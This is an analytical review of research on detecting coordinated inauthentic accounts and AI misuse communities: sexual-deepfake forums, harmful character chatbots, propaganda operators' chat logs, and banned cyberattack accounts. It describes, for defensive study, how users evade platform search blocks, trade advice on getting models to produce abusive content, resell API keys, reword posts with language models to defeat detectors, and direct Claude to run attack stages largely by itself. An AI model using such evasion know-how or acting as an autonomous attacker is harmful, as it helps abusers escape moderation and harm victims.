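Coordination analysis suited the 940 Twitter accounts that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied in *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* (Uren, Thomas and Wallis, 2019), which posted during Beijing office hours. Twitter had already linked the accounts to the Chinese state, so the researchers did not have to find the network among millions of ordinary users. They set out to learn how it was run.

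The accounts gave locations around the world, but many of them kept the same working day. In early 2018, 193 accounts attacked Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong publisher whom Chinese police had detained. They posted at least 350 tweets in exactly one month and largely stopped at weekends and over Chinese New Year. On Sunday 9 December 2018, Chinese state media announced the arrest of ten protesting army veterans, and accounts in the set started tweeting about it at 8:43 Beijing time. They posted 683 tweets, spaced a few minutes apart, until 15:52, then resumed for two hours late in the evening. The operators seem to have kept office hours even on a Sunday.

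Some of the activity was probably automated. One account posted the same attack on an exiled businessman 41 times over seven months, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour.

An office timetable is good evidence of coordination here because the accounts claimed to be unconnected people in different countries, who would not all stop for the same holidays. It is weaker evidence of where the office was, because Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore are in the same time zone as Beijing. Twitter also hadn't explained how it chose the accounts, and the Australian team could not check the link to the Chinese state itself. The institute, known as ASPI, later reported that the office-hours pattern was particularly obvious in a second set of accounts, which Twitter released in June 2020.

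Uren and colleagues found much less in the part of the study closest to the standard algorithm, a map of who retweeted whom in June 2019. It showed no sign of sophisticated coordination. Several of the central accounts were promoting the sex industry, apparently a remnant of their earlier use for spam. More than 630 tweets contained phrases such as "test new owner", which suggests that the accounts had changed hands. A similarity score based on an account's whole history would therefore have mixed the habits of different owners.

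A researcher would learn much less from posting times on a forum for sexual deepfakes. Members who live in the same region and have jobs or classes tend to post in the same evening hours, and they haven't claimed to live anywhere else. A seller who posts during regular office hours, though, may have paid staff.

### Sellers and resellers

Sellers are the members of a misuse community most likely to pretend. Someone who runs five storefronts under five names may want to look like five competitors, or to keep trading when a platform closes one of them. Coordination analysis was built to find this kind of hidden operator with several identities.

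Studies of other online businesses suggest that it can work. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that passed usernames among themselves. One cluster of six accounts had shared seven names, some of which seemed to belong to opposing political movements. The accounts posed as fundraisers for both sides to try to take money from each. Accounts are unlikely to swap usernames by coincidence, so this is far stronger evidence of coordination than a shared link.

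The same study searched cryptocurrency data for accounts that posted in the same half-hour periods. It found groups that seemed to be talking up a coin's price to sell at a profit. It also found many clusters of coordinated spam and advertising, which the researchers had not been looking for. Someone monitoring sellers of nudification apps would be more interested in these clusters.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes the closest match to a seller with several storefronts. It used synchronised posting to find a cluster of accounts that appeared to imitate or amplify an official account with 140,000 followers. The cluster's videos had identical hashtags and descriptions but typically led to different PayPal donation links. The study calls this likely inauthentic coordination. One operator with several PayPal accounts would produce this pattern, but so might several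 fraudsters who had copied the same successful formula.

Sellers are easier to link than propagandists in one respect, because customers must be able to contact and pay them. Two storefronts rarely share a contact name or payment address, so the algorithm gives such a match a high weight. Sellers can hide the connection by using a different address for each shop, as in the TikTok case, or a link that redirects. Vargas and colleagues encountered redirects when they compared links in Twitter's archives. Many links were shortened, and some of the sites behind them no longer existed, so the team matched the short versions. Two different short links to the same shop would not have matched.

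Reseller networks are harder to interpret. Ten independent people who resell the same stolen chatbot access may all paste their supplier's description and price list. They would score close to 1.0 and cluster together because they share a supplier, not an owner. That can still be worth knowing, because action against the supplier could affect all ten. To find out whether one person runs several of the shops, an investigator needs traces that a supplier wouldn't hand out, such as swapped usernames or profiles that change at the same moment.

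None of these studies examined sellers of criminal AI services, so the case for using the method on them rests on analogy.

### AI-run accounts and reworded posts

Some accounts in and around these communities may have no person writing their posts. The best-documented examples come from propaganda on Telegram. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 accounts that posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border, and posted pro-Russian comments that a language model had probably written.

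Graphika's investigators linked the accounts by their shared profile images, simultaneous profile changes and similar phrasing. A few profiles contained the prompt that told the model how to reply. The accounts also ignored context. When one channel posted a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den, the network responded within minutes with 28 indignant comments, many about US policy. Under an advertisement for skincare products, it left 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and American immigration. Ordinary users noticed, and administrators banned some of the accounts.

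DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), produced with the firm OpenMinds, covers a larger network of 3,634 automated accounts aimed at Ukrainians under Russian occupation. According to DFRLab, the accounts left more than 316,000 comments on channels about the occupied territories between January 2024 and April 2025. That averages about 87 comments per account over sixteen months, so the moderator of a single channel might have seen very little of any one account.

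The network Graphika studied made mistakes that a more careful operator could avoid. The best test of whether detection works without those mistakes is an experiment by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, whose Telegram collection on the Middle East was described earlier. They had a language model write fictional campaigns and planted them among the real messages, so they knew which channels a detector should find. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four posts that pushed the campaign's message.

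The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so a score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easy case | Score | Hard case | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.0 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting time | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
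| Links | Posts share a link | 1.0 | No shared link | No use |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels | 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.0 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Rewording a post with a language model takes almost no effort, and it completely defeats a search for identical text. A detector that compares meaning still works, even when half of the channels write in Russian and half in English, as long as the campaign posts in high volume.

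The respectable-looking scores for quiet campaigns don't reflect how far ordinary channels outnumber campaign channels. Among the ten channels that the meaning-based detector ranked as most suspicious, at most one on average belonged to the campaign. In the hardest version, a setting loose enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32 channels. Most of the wrongly flagged channels relay the same sources as one another. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but none of the eight Israeli channels.

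Rewording makes the method harder to use on a misuse community. It removes the signals that ordinary forum members rarely share by accident, such as identical text, and leaves similarity of meaning. But members who all ask how to get better results from the same image generator will write posts with similar meanings even if they aren't coordinating.

Shared retweets can also reveal coordination when accounts reword their posts. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested detectors on 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to promote harmful content such as cryptocurrency scams. These accounts amplified one another, and a search for shared retweets found all of them with 99% precision. Pacheco and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that campaigns using a language model to paraphrase would still repeat the same hashtags, but a search for shared hashtags found only 21% of the accounts in this network.

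Timing may also become less useful. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The accounts halved their output and slowed their posting, and more of the pro-Russian ones fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The company's detection models averaged 86% precision and 83% recall. The company used them only to find accounts that post openly partisan material over a long time, which is easier than finding a second account in a hobby forum.

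It may also be possible to spot AI-written text by its style. In a simulation where a language model imitated 100 real Telegram channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier that separated the model's posts from the channels' own with a score of 0.96. But this only identifies who or what wrote a post, and a forum member who asks a chatbot to tidy up a question is still one person with one account.

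In the same simulation, when a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts, those channels became about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones. A detector that had found the loud campaigns perfectly in real data then scored around 0.6. Members of an AI misuse community are presumably more willing than most people to let a model write for them, and the more of them do so, the more these separate people will look like one operator.

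## What do maps of a community's members and discussions reveal?

In a misuse community, it is often more useful to know who associates with whom, what members discuss and who supplies the others than to search for hidden operators. Analysts answer these questions by mapping either accounts or posts.

### Follower maps and content maps

On a follower map, each dot is an account. Software places two accounts close together if they follow many of the same accounts, even if their owners have never communicated, and then divides the dots into clusters. An analyst reads some of the accounts in each cluster and labels the cluster, for example "local politics" or "music fans".

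Graphika built its business on maps like these. Its founder, John Kelly, developed the approach by mapping weblogs, and Graphika's *Our Story* emphasises the relationships between people over the posts they write. For an early map, *Mapping Russian Twitter* (Etling, Faris and colleagues, 2012) reduced more than 50 million Russian-language tweets to a core of 10,285 users. The software had no built-in knowledge of Russia, but it found clusters that a Russian would recognise, including politics, technology, music and several Russian regions. *Co-Following on Twitter* (2014) took the opposite approach, treating two accounts as similar if the same people followed both.

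Each dot on a content map is a post. Software turns each post's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places posts with similar lists near one another, so posts that ask the same question in different words should appear close together. Analysts then read the posts in each cluster and name its themes.

Some maps combine members and discussions by placing accounts according to what they write. In March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CASM Technology's *message based community detection on twitter* did this for accounts that had used two hashtags supporting Putin and Russia. The analysis started from 349,779 tweets and retweets by 128,597 users.

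### What a cluster means

A cluster on a follower map shows that people pay attention to the same accounts, but not why. An account in a cluster about eating disorders may belong to someone who is ill, someone who has recovered, a worried sister or a researcher. People also rarely unfollow accounts they have lost interest in, so a cluster can reflect interests they had years ago.

Follows are also not specific to any one topic. *Integrating sentiment and social structure to determine preference alignments* (2017) studied Twitter users who discussed Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage. The researchers found 17 communities when they grouped users by who mentioned whom, but only seven when they grouped them by who followed whom. Those seven reflected a general interest in other people's posts beyond the referendum.

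Posts in a content cluster share a subject, but their writers may disagree about it. Similarly, *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) mapped accounts that used the same hashtags at the same time and found that some clusters contained political opponents.

An odd-looking cluster isn't proof of a covert operation either. *Followback Clusters, Satellite Audiences, and Bridge Nodes* (2023) mapped Twitter accounts during the 2020 US election by linking accounts whose posts the same people shared. In three clusters of accounts that followed one another back, almost 38% of the people who shared their posts were on the map themselves, compared with less than 1% in the main political clusters. These accounts heavily promoted one another, as a network of fake accounts would. But earlier reporting had indicated that ordinary Trump supporters probably ran at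 least some of them.

### Graphika's study of harmful chatbots

In March 2025, Graphika used its maps to study people who build harmful character chatbots. Graphika's *Character Flaws* is a direct transfer of influence-operation methods. It lists the builders' TTPs and ends with a key to its estimative language. The analysts drew on four kinds of source:

- **Chatbot platforms.** They chose five prominent sites by monthly traffic, typed in search terms for each kind of harm, and looked for chatbots that were active on 31 January 2025.
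- **Reddit.** They took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight subreddits, covering August 2024 to January 2025, and made a content map of them.
- **X.** They used a follower map of accounts interested in eating disorders and self-harm, which had clusters in several languages, to find posts and links about building chatbots.
- **4chan and Discord.** They read archived 4chan posts and public Discord servers.

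More than 10,000 chatbots were labelled as sexualised minors or offered sexual role-play involving minors. Violent extremist chatbots were far rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made chatbots. Most of those impersonating mass shooters seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with the killings as a backstory, so even fewer were made to spread an ideology.

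Graphika also found that some communities long predate chatbots, while others formed because of them. People interested in eating disorders and self-harm already had networks on X and Tumblr, as did fans of serial killers and mass shooters, and they adopted chatbots as another way to pursue those interests. Some built "coaches" that berate users for eating, and others built companions that claim to be starving too. The makers of extreme sexual chatbots formed the second kind of community, gathering anonymously on 4chan, Discord and specialised subreddits to trade advice on getting models to produce this content.

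A follower map suits the older networks because their members follow one another, but it would largely miss the newer groups. Graphika therefore made a content map of Reddit, where people gather around a subject and follower relationships matter less. An investigator with only the follower map might have concluded that harmful chatbots were mainly an eating-disorder problem.

The newer groups did not share one set of values either. Reddit users generally agreed that under-18s should stay off adult chatbot platforms, but disagreed about which sexual scenarios were acceptable. Graphika found little concern about sexualised minors on 4chan's technology board, where people had long discussed making such characters.

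### How far to trust the chatbot counts

Almost all of the 10,000 chatbots came from one website, where people share files that describe characters. Graphika counted 7,140 chatbots there labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 labelled as underage characters in explicit or implied paedophile scenarios. It found "over 100" on the other four platforms combined. The total is therefore weak evidence of how common such chatbots are elsewhere.

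The total also depends on how many chatbots had both kinds of label. The site had about 11,000 chatbots if none did, but only 7,140 if all 4,000 were also among the 7,140, in which case the headline figure would be too high. Graphika does not explain how it handled this overlap.

The low numbers on the other platforms may be partly due to the search method. According to Graphika, some platforms block search terms, and users get around this by searching external catalogues. Creators also disguise characters' ages and misspell names. A search would therefore find fewer of these chatbots on a site that forbids them than on one that lets people label them openly, even if both had the same number. Daniel Siegel, one of the report's authors, said in CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that many of these companies were small startups still working out how to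 handle abuse, and that moderation varied a lot between them.

A count of chatbots is also a poor guide to how much people use them. Examples on the site with the most chatbots showed between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, while one character on another platform, in a scenario about sexual abuse, showed 4.5 million. A few popular chatbots on a platform that hosts fewer of them could account for more conversations than thousands of rarely used ones.

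None of these problems affects the more qualitative findings, such as the difference between old and new communities, because those come from reading what people wrote. But the findings are almost two years old, and the models these people use have changed a great deal since.

### Roles in a sexual deepfake forum

A map can also show what each member does for the others. Medeiros and colleagues mapped this using the 4chan and Reddit comments they had collected.

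The researchers labelled 400 4chan comments by hand, recording the writer's role, what the writer was doing and which tools or files the comment mentioned. They then used software to label the other 280,000 or so, and linked each comment to the ones it replied to. On 200 held-back comments, the software's F1 score was 0.92 for tools and files, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions, so findings that rest on actions are the least reliable.

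About 29% of the comments came from people posting images they had made. Only 1.3% (3,659 comments) came from "educators", who shared guides and answered technical questions. These comments got more replies on average than the others. Members wanted to learn, and three quarters of the requests for tools and files were for things that would let them make images themselves.

One reason may be that asking others for images rarely worked. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for an image and found only 62 that had been fulfilled. The true number fulfilled is probably higher, because the software was weak at recognising actions and the count leaves out images posted without replying to the request. Even so, newcomers seem to have been more likely to get instruction than an image.

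The researchers wanted to know whether educators turn onlookers into makers. They could follow only the 391 people who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted images they had made, and 71 of them had first appeared in another role. Of those 71, 40 (56%) had interacted with an educator before they started posting images.

The study treats this as evidence that educators help create new makers, which is plausible, but 56% means little without a comparison. Frequent posters will encounter educators anyway, and the study doesn't report how many named users met an educator and never made an image. People who use a name on an anonymous board are also unusual, so the result may not apply to other users.

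On Reddit, the important role was advertising. The researchers found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one of 54 commercial nudification apps. Two thirds of them contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. The average promoter posted such links only 2.4 times. This looks more like many customers each advertising a little in return for credits than a few paid spammers, although some of the activity looked automated. An analyst looking for coordination could easily mistake these promoters for one operator.

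### A different board, a different picture

*From Celebrities to Anyone* shows how much these findings depend on where researchers look. It covers 41 days in early 2026 on another 4chan board, where the community in the earlier study had moved. The researchers collected 80,366 posts and analysed the images and videos themselves, identifying 24,105 items of sexual material made without consent.

Private individuals were the targets of 55.8% of these items, and requests for images of private people outnumbered requests for images of celebrities by nearly three to one. In the data of Medeiros and colleagues, however, the software labelled 6,098 comments as requests for images of celebrities and 190 as requests for images of people the commenter knew.

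The difference is partly due to the board, which exists for requests and so attracts people who have a particular person in mind. The method also contributes. Someone who wants an image of a classmate may post her photograph and a word or two, and software that reads only text can't determine who she is.

The image study's software for telling celebrities from other people was right on 88% of 100 test images. The researchers also treated all 8,203 videos as abusive after checking 200 and finding that more than 98% were. These errors could shift the 55.8% somewhat, but they could hardly account for the full gap between the two studies.

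A small group did much of the work here as well. The most prolific maker produced 780 items, and some makers ran their own threads with a menu of effects and rules for customers. The same people taught newcomers how to make images.

### Stages of fraud on a dark-web forum

Researchers of ordinary cybercrime have gone further in mapping who does what. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied fraud on a large English-language dark web forum. They started from its main fraud community, ranked the others by how often people there mentioned them, and took the top 20. After they removed general discussion areas, marketplaces' own channels and very quiet communities, nine remained, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts between February 2018 and January 2026.

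They assigned the nine communities to six stages of a fraud:

1. Capability: hacking tools and technical skills.
2. Data acquisition: stolen card details and similar data.
3. Technique: methods for carrying out fraud.
4. Identity forgery: fake documents.
5. Execution: using all this against banks.
6. Extraction: laundering the proceeds.

Most accounts (71.6%) posted in only one stage. The 8.8% that posted in three or more wrote 48.4% of all the material. Sundriyal and colleagues identify 89 "full-chain operators", accounts that were active in all of the last three stages and at least one of the first three. These accounts wrote 6.8% of all the material, and their median time on the forum was more than two years.

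The name is a slight overstatement. An account could qualify while missing two of the six stages, and posting about bank fraud or laundering does not prove that someone has done either. People who write a lot are also more likely to appear in many communities. Still, 89 accounts are few enough for investigators to read everything they wrote.

The researchers also wanted to know which stages share members. They reassigned each account's communities at random 500 times, keeping the number per account the same, and compared the real overlaps with the random ones.

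| Stages | Accounts in both | Expected by chance, according to the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data acquisition and technique | 9,226 | 2,892 |
| Capability and technique | 4,362 | 1,600 |
| Capability and data acquisition | 3,462 | 1,603 |
| Identity forgery and extraction | 481 | 1,606 |
| Identity forgery and execution | 298 | 1,602 |
| Execution and extraction | 259 | 892 |

They concluded that the first three stages form one tightly connected group, while the last three are separate populations of specialists.

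The expected numbers make this doubtful. Only 2,065 accounts ever posted in the execution stage, yet the random model predicts that 1,602 of them would also post about forged identities. This seems to be because the model doesn't account for the size of each community. It predicts about 2,900 shared accounts for every pair of stages with two communities each, although the communities range from about 600 accounts to more than 25,000. Under such a model, large communities will seem to share more members than chance would produce and small ones fewer, whatever their members do.

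A rougher comparison suggests that the populations are not separate. Of the accounts in the execution stage, 14% also posted about forged identities, compared with 11% of all accounts in the data, and 13% posted about laundering, compared with 7%. A proper test would also hold community sizes fixed. Until someone runs one, the count of accounts that span several stages is more reliable than the claim about separate populations.

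The study also searched for 32 AI-related terms and found them in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. Of these, 62% were in the hacking community. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month after it.

The last two stages had only eight mentions between them. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in one stage and 27 months after in the other. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that investigators could use this delay to estimate how much warning they would get by watching the earlier stages, but eight mentions are far too few for that. The advice to watch the hacking community first is still sound, since most of the talk about AI is there.

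The same approach could work for an AI misuse community. A researcher could divide the activity around sexual deepfakes into stages, such as obtaining photographs, sharing models, teaching, making images, distributing them and taking payment, and then look for the accounts that connect the stages. But very few people on 4chan use a name, so a researcher could trace hardly anyone there from one stage to the next.

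### Extremist images and propagandists' own discussions

Extremist image makers are harder to map, partly because the existing data are thin. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) studied how people on 4chan's politics board used image generators. They collected about 900 images from April to July 2024, and an AI-image detector flagged 100 of them. The analysis covers 66 unique images, of which 46 showed recognisable figures, 19 had racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and six had Nazi-related imagery.

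More than 800 of the 900 images came from one Twitter account that reposts material from the 4chan board, and only about 100 came from the board's own threads. The themes may therefore reflect the taste of whoever runs the account. The numbers don't show what share of the board's images were made with AI, or what share of its AI images were racist. The study confirms that people on the board were making extremist propaganda with image generators in 2024 and exchanging advice on how to do it, but it did not map who gave the advice.

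Propagandists discuss AI among themselves too. Wallner, Copeland and Giustozzi (2025) used a commercial monitoring platform to study channels linked to or aligned with the Russian state, mostly on Telegram. Their paper, *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, was published by the British defence think tank RUSI. They searched for relevant channels in Russian and English, read posts about AI from different periods and groups, then looked closely at channels linked to the Wagner mercenary group and at pro-Russian hackers.

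Some of these channels work much like a misuse community. One advertised for "text generation specialists" and people experienced with particular image generators. Hacker channels shared tutorials and lists of AI tools. Members also complained a lot. Users objected that Russian chatbots would not confirm that Crimea is Russian, and many preferred Western tools. Wagner-linked channels criticised other Russian propagandists for crude AI fakes that damaged the credibility of better work.

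Discussions among propagandists can tell investigators things the finished posts can't, such as which tools the makers want, which skills they lack and what they think of one another's work. But Wallner and colleagues don't say how many channels or posts they examined, so a reader can't judge whether a complaint was common or came from one person. Groups also use public channels partly to promote themselves. The paper describes a hacker group that presents Western reports about it as proof of its success, and such a group has reason to exaggerate its use of AI. RUSI notes that the paper does not assess planning by senior intelligence officials, who presumably don't discuss it on Telegram.

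### Where a map points to action

Maps are most useful for finding the few people and services on which many others depend. In the clearest example, *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit, and 98.7% of the models were on a single archive site. Nearly all had first appeared on two mainstream model-sharing sites, and 63% had been deleted from the original site at least once, by which time the archive had a copy. The researchers conclude that mainstream sites should concentrate on stopping such models before publication. The archive is also an obvious target for action, but the researchers withheld its name to avoid sending people there.

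Guides are another bottleneck. In the 4chan community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, someone posted links to the same guides in each new thread. The guides contained instructions and links to 156 models for making images of 141 famous women. Many had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Removing a page that every newcomer reads probably does more than removing one image, but the study didn't measure whether fewer people learned to make images after the guides went offline.

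Payments and rewards may be easier to change. In October 2025, the most frequently mentioned nudification app on Reddit changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that much of the advertising had come from users trying to earn free credits. However, this evidence comes from one app, and some users moved to others.

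The evidence for a second apparent effect is weaker. In May 2025, a large model-sharing site removed models of real people, and mentions of tools and files on 4chan briefly rose in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that activity may have moved to 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, after the removal, so they can't compare the rise with earlier levels.

For hosted models, the suppliers worth identifying are people who resell access. Graphika found eight services on 4chan that offered access to commercial models, including through resold API keys, the codes that connect software to a customer's account with an AI company. A company that learns of such a service can search its own telemetry for the accounts behind it.

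Acting against key people is less certain to work. Sundriyal and colleagues recommend that police focus on the 89 accounts and others like them because these accounts last for years and write a lot. But a person who loses an anonymous account can open another, and none of these studies tested whether a community shrinks when its most active members disappear. An arrest would be a stronger test than a ban, but police would need a name, which a map does not provide.

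Graphika concluded that, unlike erotic chatbots, those spreading extremist ideology seemed to be made by individuals with no community behind them, which would leave no supplier to find. The platforms that host these chatbots are better placed to act, and with no more than 50 on any one site, they could check each one by hand.

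## What do chat logs show that public posts do not?

An AI company that runs a hosted model can read the questions users asked, the drafts the model returned, and often an explanation of what the drafts were for, while crawls and maps record only what people chose to show others. Companies now use their chat records to investigate misuse, and much of their method comes from the teams that removed propaganda from social media.

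### From social media to chatbots

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, divides the work into six steps in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigators:

1. Detect. Leads come from automated tools and enforcement staff, and also from partner organisations and open sources.
2. Investigate. Staff review the activity to understand what the person was doing and how.
3. Attribute. They work out who is responsible, where the evidence allows.
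4. Disrupt. They ban the accounts.
5. Strengthen. They use the findings to improve policies and classifiers, the software that flags or blocks prohibited requests.
6. Share. They pass on what they learned to governments, other investigators and sometimes the public.

Meta's takedowns follow a similar order, but a ban by an AI company usually has less effect. When Meta removes a network, its posts disappear too, whereas people banned by OpenAI keep their accounts on other sites until those sites act. This makes it more important for AI companies to exchange information with others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. OpenAI's investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and the company later sent its findings to industry partners and the authorities.

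Some people who studied influence operations now investigate AI misuse. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, co-founded the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, was Graphika's first head of investigations and led threat intelligence at Meta. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, he discovered and named the Spamouflage campaign in 2019. He said that in most of the cases he had seen at OpenAI, existing operations had fitted AI into their old way of working.

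OpenAI's reports also resemble earlier research on propaganda. For both operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, the first heading is "Actor" and the last is "Impact", with the group's activities in between, which is close to the actor, behaviour, content and effect scheme that researchers already used. At another public event, OpenAI investigators stressed that, like platforms before them, they look for deception and hidden coordination rather than political opinions.

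### Plans, drafts and reports to the boss

Chat logs can reveal an operation while it is still being planned. Nimmo described a user, probably working for a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for monitoring the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would match plane and train bookings against lists of people. No social network could have found this plan, because nobody had posted anything. But OpenAI found no sign that the user had built the system with its models, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had built it with another company's models.

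Users also tell chatbots about their jobs. In OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025), a case of suspected covert propaganda from China, the users drafted internal performance reviews, and one stated in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. Outside researchers almost never get such a direct statement. People can lie to a chatbot, though they have less reason to than when they write for the public.

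Another clue in the logs is the language of the prompts. Investigators used to catch foreign operators by their mistakes in English, but a chatbot removes most of these. In both October 2026 cases, the posts and articles appeared in the audience's languages, while Antoniuk reports that the operators wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and Persian.

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after a fake persona, Mia Clark. The operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material, so an investigator looking only for AI-written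 propaganda would have missed much of the accounts' activity.

The internal reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform. This led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably controlled the centre, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). From public evidence alone, the centre would have looked independent. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) notes that it had published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Its apparently unwitting employees were real people, so a search for fake accounts or copied text might well have found nothing suspicious.

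However, the operators were writing to impress a boss. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against accepting their claims of impact. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. They said some schools had complied and sent photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. There is therefore good evidence that the stories ran, but what happened in the schools is known much more from the operators' own account.

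The logs also did not show who the superior was. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the two groups were the same. In July, outside investigators had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but they did not establish a link to Dark Clark. OpenAI holds payment records, so it can test such a link better than those investigators could.

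The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Readers would have seen what looked like ordinary freelance journalism, but not the private pitches and internal reports behind it. Even so, OpenAI could not identify the operators and said only that they resembled a commercial company running a campaign for hire.

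### What 832 banned accounts did

Single cases don't show what is common, so Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts whose activity they didn't know in enough detail.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, extracted its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of cyberattackers' methods from which DISARM borrows its layout. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics.

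Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, but then someone who had written working malware and had no known victim would score zero. Adding the factors avoids this, but the score then measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

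Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase. The way they chose the accounts could also explain part of it, because if Anthropic had learned to gather more detail about serious attackers, more of them would have qualified for the study. For the same reason, these data can't show that the number of attackers using AI is growing, although the researchers say it is.

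Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk, but part of the difference probably comes from the scoring method, since someone already moving through a victim's network will tend to score higher for harm.

More surprisingly, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. When the researchers removed skill from the score and compared it with what remained, the correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the differences in the rest. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

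The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack largely by itself. ATT&CK was written for human attackers and had no entry for this, so a full list of the campaign's techniques could still leave out what made it dangerous.

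### Does skill still identify an actor?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators had long thought that a very well-made operation suggested a state, or at least an organisation with money and trained staff.

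In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform. The records included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking espionage group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

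Investigators then have to rely more on other evidence. Anthropic linked one group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, because an operator spoke Russian, the targets and methods fit Russian state espionage, and the link was consistent with public reporting. Only some of this evidence came from the chat logs.

Prompt logs from attackers' own computers complicate the claim about skill. Many AI coding tools save a record of the conversation on the machine where they run, and attackers are sometimes careless with these records. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, collected such logs. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, sorts the uses they showed into three kinds: writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns at a larger scale, and searching for security flaws.

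Talos found that results depended largely on the attacker's skill. Novices could produce working malicious programs, but these had few functions and the novices struggled to improve them. Experts built far more capable tools.

This partly conflicts with Anthropic's conclusion, but the two groups measured different things. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each account was, counting possible as well as actual harm, while Talos judged the quality of what people built. In its September report, Anthropic also presents its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". A few amateurs can get remarkable results while many others get poor ones. If so, an impressive attack would no longer prove that a professional was behind it, but a clumsy one would still suggest an amateur.

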